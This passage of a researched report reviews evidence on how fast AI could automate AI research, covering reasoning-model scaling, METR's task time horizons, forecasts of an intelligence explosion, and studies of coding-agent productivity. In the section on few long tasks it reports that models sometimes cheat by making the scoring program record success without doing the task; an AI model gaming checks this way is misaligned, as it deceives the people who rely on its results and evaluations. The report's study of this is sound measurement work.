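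OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but disclosed little about how it trained the model. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a version called R1-Zero, which learned without any human examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's reward came from fixed rules that checked whether its answer matched the correct one or its code worked, and whether it had used the required format.

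R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. To train R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. It had the resulting model write many answers, then trained on the best of them along with other material, about 800,000 samples in all. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless.

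People can get better answers from a reasoning model by letting it reason for longer. This is called *inference-time scaling* ("inference" means running a model after its training). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* showed the effect on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. o1's score rose from roughly 20 percent to roughly 80 percent when it used 100 times as much computation to answer. Each tenfold increase added about 30 points, so the second 30 points took ten times as much extra computation as the first.

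### The case for a faster takeoff

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how, by late 2024, models much bigger than GPT-4 had reportedly brought only modest practical gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text to train them on. If pretraining had been the only way to improve models, forecasts based on ever larger training runs would have been in doubt.

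Reasoning training gave developers another way to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new method rather than to much more training computation. Developers also had a lot of room to increase the computation used for reasoning training. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions to pretrain a single model. OpenAI used ten times as much computation for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after the finished version of o1.

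Reasoning models improved fastest at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This matters for takeoff because much of AI research is programming. AI could start to speed up its own development while still poor at most other jobs.

How much reasoning models would speed up takeoff depends on whether their gains spread to work without clear right answers. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written before o3's release, describes a slow scenario in which they don't. People still have to choose research directions and find new concepts, so AI only doubles the speed of their work. In the fast scenario, developers learn to train models on messier tasks too, and AI eventually does most of the research. Models could get excellent scores in mathematics in either scenario.

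Developers can also train models on answers that took a lot of computation to produce. If a model solves a problem only after very long reasoning, they can train the next model to give the same answer with much less, then let the new model reason at length about harder problems. Ord calls repeating this process *iterated distillation and amplification*. Extra computation amplifies what the model can do, and training distils the result into a model that no longer needs the extra computation.

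DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It searched thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network picked alone, trained the network to match those moves, and then used the improved network to guide the next search. Within 72 hours, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it could play at a professional level without search.

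Ord thinks the same loop could make language models improve much faster and would arguably count as recursive self-improvement. A laboratory could run it privately for many rounds and release only the final model, so the public would see a sudden jump. There were signs that companies had started doing part of this. Reports suggested that OpenAI had trained o3 on answers from o1, and Epoch AI suspected that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 had learned from a reasoning model, because it was so good at mathematics. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and as of October 2025, Ord had not seen any laboratory make the full loop work for language models. He warned that it might stall after a few rounds or work only in areas such as mathematics and code.

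### Running Davidson's model again

In early 2025, an analyst re-ran Tom Davidson's takeoff model with two main changes, the first being faster growth in effective compute. The original settings had effective compute growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's data showed training compute growing by a factor of four to five a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, which together make roughly twelvefold annual growth.

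The analyst also cut the estimate of the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The new figure was based on a guess that o1 and other models of late 2024, which had used around 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had put the gap in computation between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all of them at six orders of magnitude, so the gap from 2.5 percent was a little over five.

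| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

After considering more and less favourable inputs, the analyst settled on about 2030. The analyst also forecast a shorter takeoff, with automation rising from 20 percent to 100 percent in two to three years instead of four, and superintelligence following within another one to two years.

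The re-run is better evidence about the date than about the length of takeoff. It kept Davidson's assumptions about the gap between 20 and 100 percent and about the returns to software research. AI crossed the gap sooner mainly because effective compute was growing faster. Reasoning models affected the result only through the 2.5 percent guess, which the analyst admitted was hard to support with data. The analyst thought reasoning training might speed up progress but didn't estimate the effect.

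### The case for a slower takeoff

Ord's main argument for slower progress starts from the same o1 results. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares o1's gains from more thinking with its gains from more reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised its AIME score only from about 33 to 66 percent. The score rose about half as steeply as it did with more thinking, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much for thinking. In a later OpenAI chart, a 10,000-fold increase across o1 and o3 raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent, which fits this estimate.

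Companies could afford such increases because their spending on reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs had become equal for Grok 4 in July 2025.

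Ord then estimates what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Earlier research suggested that getting the same improvement from longer thinking would take about 1,000 times as much inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so its computation would have to grow a millionfold. For a model like Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's huge data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended.

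Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had reached a similar conclusion about the growth rate without relying on the slope of OpenAI's chart. It estimates that R1's reasoning training used about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year. Projecting the pace from o1 to o3 far into the future therefore mistakes a one-time catch-up for a lasting trend. Progress could still be fast if developers found better training methods or better problems to train on.

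Reinforcement learning may also teach models less broadly than pretraining does. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that during most of pretraining, each token gives a model about three bits of information to learn from (one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question). In reinforcement learning, a model might write 10,000 tokens before finding out only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. On tasks that take people an hour or more, he guesses that it might write a million tokens. It would then get roughly a millionth as much information as in pretraining for the same computation.

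These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord points out that not all bits are equally useful. Knowing whether a program works is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Giving partial credit could also provide more information. He guesses that reinforcement learning will keep producing deep skill in the areas developers train for, but fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. DeepMind's superhuman Go program, for example, couldn't play noughts and crosses. This narrowness is a good reason to doubt that high mathematics scores mean AI can do every job, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will speed up AI research, because laboratories can train for that directly.

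The amount of inference a model needs affects takeoff more directly. Davidson's very fast last stage depended on having enough chips to run 100 million AI researchers as soon as the first one existed. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Davidson's 100 million researchers would become one million. In his example, they would need years rather than about a month to double the efficiency of AI software.

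The first human-level AI might cost more to run than a person's wages. Safety researchers could then study it, and governments could see what it did, before companies could afford to use it everywhere, which is the kind of warning a slow takeoff was supposed to provide.

### How long do the high costs last?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) questions both the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high inference costs will last. It accepts Ord's point that much of the benefit of reasoning training comes through longer outputs, which cost money each time. But it argues that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin, because Ord read his slopes from a few data points on OpenAI's charts. Its other objection, that the o1 chart had no numbers on its computation axis, is weaker because Ord had found a later version that included the relative numbers.

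Better training methods could make the slope steeper. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, a newer kind of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase in computation to a 100-fold one. The comparison shows that the slope can change, but it used much less computation than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish the slope for the leading models by 2026.

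The evidence on inference costs is stronger. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that inference costs generally fall by very roughly five to ten times a year. They fall because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reach answers in fewer steps, and chips and software get cheaper to use.

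Epoch AI warns that the trend may look better on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent. These results still favoured a faster takeoff. If costs keep falling at that rate, the decline would offset a hundredfold higher inference cost in two to three years, even if nobody builds more chips. Davidson's one million AI researchers would become 100 million in that time.

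Inference-time scaling would then make automated researchers available earlier, while they were still expensive to run, but delay the point at which companies could run them in huge numbers. Takeoff would begin sooner but proceed more slowly at first, with a delay of only a few years. That delay would be shorter if the first automated researchers worked on making themselves cheaper to run.

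## Why did the growing length of tasks that AI can do raise expectations of a fast takeoff?

Reasoning models improved quickly at contest mathematics. But contests are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing a researcher's job, because a contest problem takes a strong student about an hour and a research project can take months. In March 2025 METR published a way to compare models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the resulting graph the most famous chart in AI. Forecasters could extend its trend from minutes of work to whole research projects.

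### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour if the person has to work out the rules from examples. Rewriting a financial testing tool to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. A program scores every answer.

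METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 21 tasks it had only researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon usually spends much less than five hours on a task that takes a human five hours.

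Finally, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together without changing the slope much.

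### The readings up to 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, re-estimates 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
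| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

The doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts later. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this acceleration comes from the new tasks, since the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days on the old set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of the original GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line steeper.

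In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slowest of the three trends would have reached about seven hours by the time of Opus 4.6, and the fastest about nine. Both are well inside the interval, so the measurement couldn't show whether progress had sped up.

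In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon series, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the series as ending there.

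Even so, these readings changed forecasts. A forecaster who had joined METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions about software made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". Extrapolating the older trend from Opus 4.5 had implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

### Extending the line to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours, or about 10,000 minutes, as their target. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes is five doublings short of that.

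| Trend | Doubling time | Five doublings | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 445 days | early 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 655 days | autumn 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 980 days | mid-2028 |

An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was half the estimate, reaching a one-month horizon would take one more doubling, which adds three to six and a half months. Using the slowest trend instead of the fastest adds a year and a half.

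The table assumes that the trend continues unchanged. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, and likewise calls its dates an extrapolation, not a forecast.

### From longer tasks to takeoff

METR's tasks resemble parts of AI research, so a longer horizon suggests that AI can do more of the work needed to build its successor. Kwa and colleagues thought AI research would likely be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the wait for month-long horizons. Going from a working day to a working month takes about 4.4 doublings. Without a speedup from AI, that would take 13 months on the fastest trend and 28 on the slowest, which gives a rough idea of how much warning people might get. After the Mythos Preview reading, Faster, Please!'s *AI can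 do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described a weekend of excitement on X, where one user suggested that AI was "taking off".

The warning could be shorter if horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. There is a good argument that they eventually must. An AI that can do everything experts can, with at least a 50 percent chance of success, has no maximum task length, so its 50 percent horizon is infinite, and steady doubling would never reach that.

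Suppose the first doubling after Opus 4.5 takes 196 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The first five doublings then take 803 days instead of 980, and the next five take only 474. The horizon becomes infinite by spring 2031, whereas with steady doublings it would still be less than three working years. If each doubling is only 5 percent shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in 2036 instead. According to a METR note (2026) by one of the original paper's main authors, this kind of assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for the first AI able to replace a company's programmers anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

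Kwa and colleagues stress that an infinite horizon means only that AI can complete tasks of any length that people can, not that its ability is unlimited. The curve could rise steeply as AI reached human level even if the AI then improved slowly, so a vertical line on METR's graph would be better evidence about when takeoff starts than about how long it lasts.

The data don't show whether horizons are already growing faster than exponentially. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The blog post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements are compatible with several kinds of growth. The shorter doubling time since 2024 could also come from a one-time gain from training models to take many actions in a row. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted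 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computation, which is the limit Ord had described for reasoning models.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found another reason for caution. They used the models' results to estimate how much harder tasks become as they get longer. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, which probably makes progress in 2024 look faster than it was. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above the range, and the doubling time from that model to Opus 4.5 was still a little under four months.

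The weakest step in the argument is inferring faster research from longer task horizons. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. If AI needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix. Working out the speed-up would require records of how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

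### Months-long research projects by 2028

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues connected METR's trend to the feedback loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They wrote that "some tentative extrapolations" suggested AI would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Tom Davidson.

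They get this by extending the trend since 2024, in which horizons double about every three months. Their wording is cautious, because doublings every 89 days from Opus 4.5 onward would produce a horizon of more than four working years by mid-2028. Even with doublings every 131 days, the horizon would reach about five working months, so their estimate could hold if progress slowed considerably.

Next they estimate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this could be ten times too high or too low. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than the models of 2026, but the first such AIs may cost more.

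Chan and colleagues also calculate how much progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. They start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Using earlier estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they conclude that each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. Nine doublings would take 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

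The result does not account for possible shortages of chips or data, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary and mixed. The result also assumes full automation, which is far more than METR's trend can establish. An AI that completes half of a set of month-long software tasks could still need people to choose its projects and deal with its failures.

### Is a 50 percent chance of success enough?

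The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50 percent success does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes.

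METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207. With a fivefold gap, models reach any given task length at 80 percent reliability 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 15 months, later than at 50 percent. The 80 percent figures may also be too low, because a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

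Much higher reliability would take longer to reach. Ord offers a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* minutes:

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With this formula, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of it. An AI that finished month-long projects 99 percent of the time would need a 50 percent horizon of nearly six working years. Getting there from a 50 percent horizon of one month would take six more doublings, which is a year and a half if each takes 89 days and more than three years if each takes 196 days.

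The measured gap between the task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success is wider than Ord's model implies, so the risk of failure probably isn't constant. METR can't check the 99 percent figure because it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length. In AI research, the usefulness of a given success rate depends heavily on how easily someone can spot a failure. A laboratory can run an agent ten times and keep a program that works, but a 50 percent success rate is of little use if nobody can tell which of ten research conclusions are right.

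### Few long tasks, and some cheating

METR has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range the leading models of 2025 had reached, and the topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train for them even by accident. METR's newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

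Small changes can therefore move the results a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. Errors in estimating task length probably also inflate the highest readings, since the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated.

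One of the paper's authors told a critic, in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive. METR argues that the long-run slope holds despite such errors, since task lengths cover a ten-thousandfold range. This argument supports the trend since 2019 better than it supports the recent acceleration, and METR concedes in its note that consistently misjudging the long tasks could give the wrong picture of 2025.

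Models also sometimes cheat by getting the scoring program to report a success without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a leading model's time horizon.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

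Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to be good evidence about real jobs. All of them can be scored by a program, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. In METR's own test on its internal software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of several hours may therefore correspond to well under an hour of an experienced employee's work.

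Kwa and colleagues checked whether messiness changed the trend by scoring their longer tasks on 16 features, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. If that holds for real work, messiness delays automation by a fixed number of doublings in task length. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the test covers only part of the difference between these tasks and real work.

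Company data from late 2026 are evidence against that reply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates from benchmarks. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Five months is a short period, but a fixed delay can't explain the gap if it keeps widening.

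METR has since tried a measure closer to open-ended research. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve equal improvement, counting wages, experiments and the cost of running the AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

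## What does progress in AI coding agents say about when AI could do AI research engineering?

AI research involves several kinds of work, and an agent could be excellent at one and poor at another. Engineers write and speed up the code for training and testing models. Running experiments means getting software to work on many chips, watching for failures and deciding how much computation to give each run. Choosing what to try and judging whether the results mean anything takes a skill researchers call *research taste*. If agents did only the engineering, researchers would get more done, but progress would still depend on how quickly people could find and judge ideas.

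Many AI researchers divide the work in a similar way. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen expected AI to get very good at coding first and then move on to developing AI by itself. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were good.

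Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the newest systems, but some participants pointed out that these companies have an incentive to impress investors. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself. But 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, and the interviewers had sought out some participants for their publications on the subject, so the study is better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many researchers believe them.

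### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Just before those interviews, METR had published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a controlled experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

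Across 246 tasks, programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. These errors are a good reason to be wary of any speedup figure based on people's own estimates.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but lost time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Many said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects. METR found evidence that the programmers' expertise and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown, and it warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. The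 people in the trial probably resemble an engineer who has maintained a laboratory's training software for years, but not a researcher writing a quick experiment from scratch.

The code that agents produced helps explain the slowdown despite high benchmark scores. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks on which agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check fixes to open-source software. The software's maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed.

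METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means programmers finished faster with AI.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

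METR (2026) considers the new numbers unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI helps. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

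METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests that the speedup grew, although programmers in the first trial felt faster even though they were working more slowly.

### Large projects with easy tests

By 2026 agents were also completing projects far larger than METR's two-hour tasks. In May 2026 the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time and finished in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three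 engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others, which hadn't seen the first copy's reasoning, looked for mistakes. The translation took about two days, and fixing the roughly 1,600 errors that then stopped the code from compiling took about 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The agents then corrected the code until it passed Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks.

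People still made the main decisions. Sumner chose to translate the program directly instead of redesigning it, and he spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions. Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing files began running commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he had those commands banned.

The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner counted 19 things that had worked before the translation and broke after it, all since fixed. In one case, a line that updated a list was inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked for developers but not for users.

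Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has a reason to make Claude look good. But Willison (2026) found evidence in his own installation of Claude Code that Anthropic was already using the translated version. This supports the claim that the software works, but not the estimate of how long people would have taken. One professor in the interview study had said that 10,000 lines of correct AI-written code would be a milestone, because AI could then rewrite most of PyTorch, a library that much of AI research depends on. The Bun translation was more than 50 times as long, although the AI had an existing program to work from.

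AI agents can complete huge projects but still do badly on some small ones. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that this is because agents do best when they can easily check their results. On such tasks, an agent can write tests, see which ones fail, fix the code and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Tasks that are easy to check also suit the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models.

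Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026, agents had a 50 percent time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be about four times. He thought their 90 percent horizon was much shorter.

He tested this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. He also gave them an AI research task, to improve something that experts had already optimised. On that task they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. This task was also easy to check, so a lack of clear feedback can't explain the difference.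 The agents had trouble finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each.

A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum suggests that the real time horizon on the large projects may be only a few days or a week, because such projects are easy to divide into small pieces. The Bun translation fits this reading, since agents could translate most files separately. A research project is harder to divide when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

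### More code, but few extra releases

Even in ordinary software, AI tools have increased the amount of code people write much more than the number of products they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who hadn't. Adopters saved 40 percent more changes to their code with tools that complete a line of code, 140 percent more once they also had agents that work alongside them, and 180 percent more once they had agents that work alone. But projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. More new apps reached the app stores, but total downloads didn't rise to match.

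Demirer and colleagues say that the steps people still do limit output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so adding more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. Suppose the two start out equally important. Under the standard formula, multiplying AI effort by 2.8 while human effort stays the same would raise output by only about 24 percent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 percent. The limit would disappear if AI took over the human steps as well.

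Code review is one of those steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached that goal in the tenth month. Programmers submitted about 12 percent more changes when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they kept using it. When the researchers controlled strictly for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, the increase was about 50 percent. The changes also got larger, so programmers weren't just dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

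Meanwhile, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Programmers didn't undo changes more often than before, so the extra code doesn't seem to have been much worse. The study didn't measure releases, and the company put no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard the company's gains as an upper bound for the industry. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its changes as AI-written, but each engineer produced only about twice as many changes as before. AI could likewise write a very high share of a laboratory's code without making its research many times faster.

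AI researchers may need less code review than a software company does, because they often run an experiment's code a few times and then throw it away. But a mistake in that code might produce a false result instead of a crash, and might go unnoticed.

### Agents attempt open-ended research

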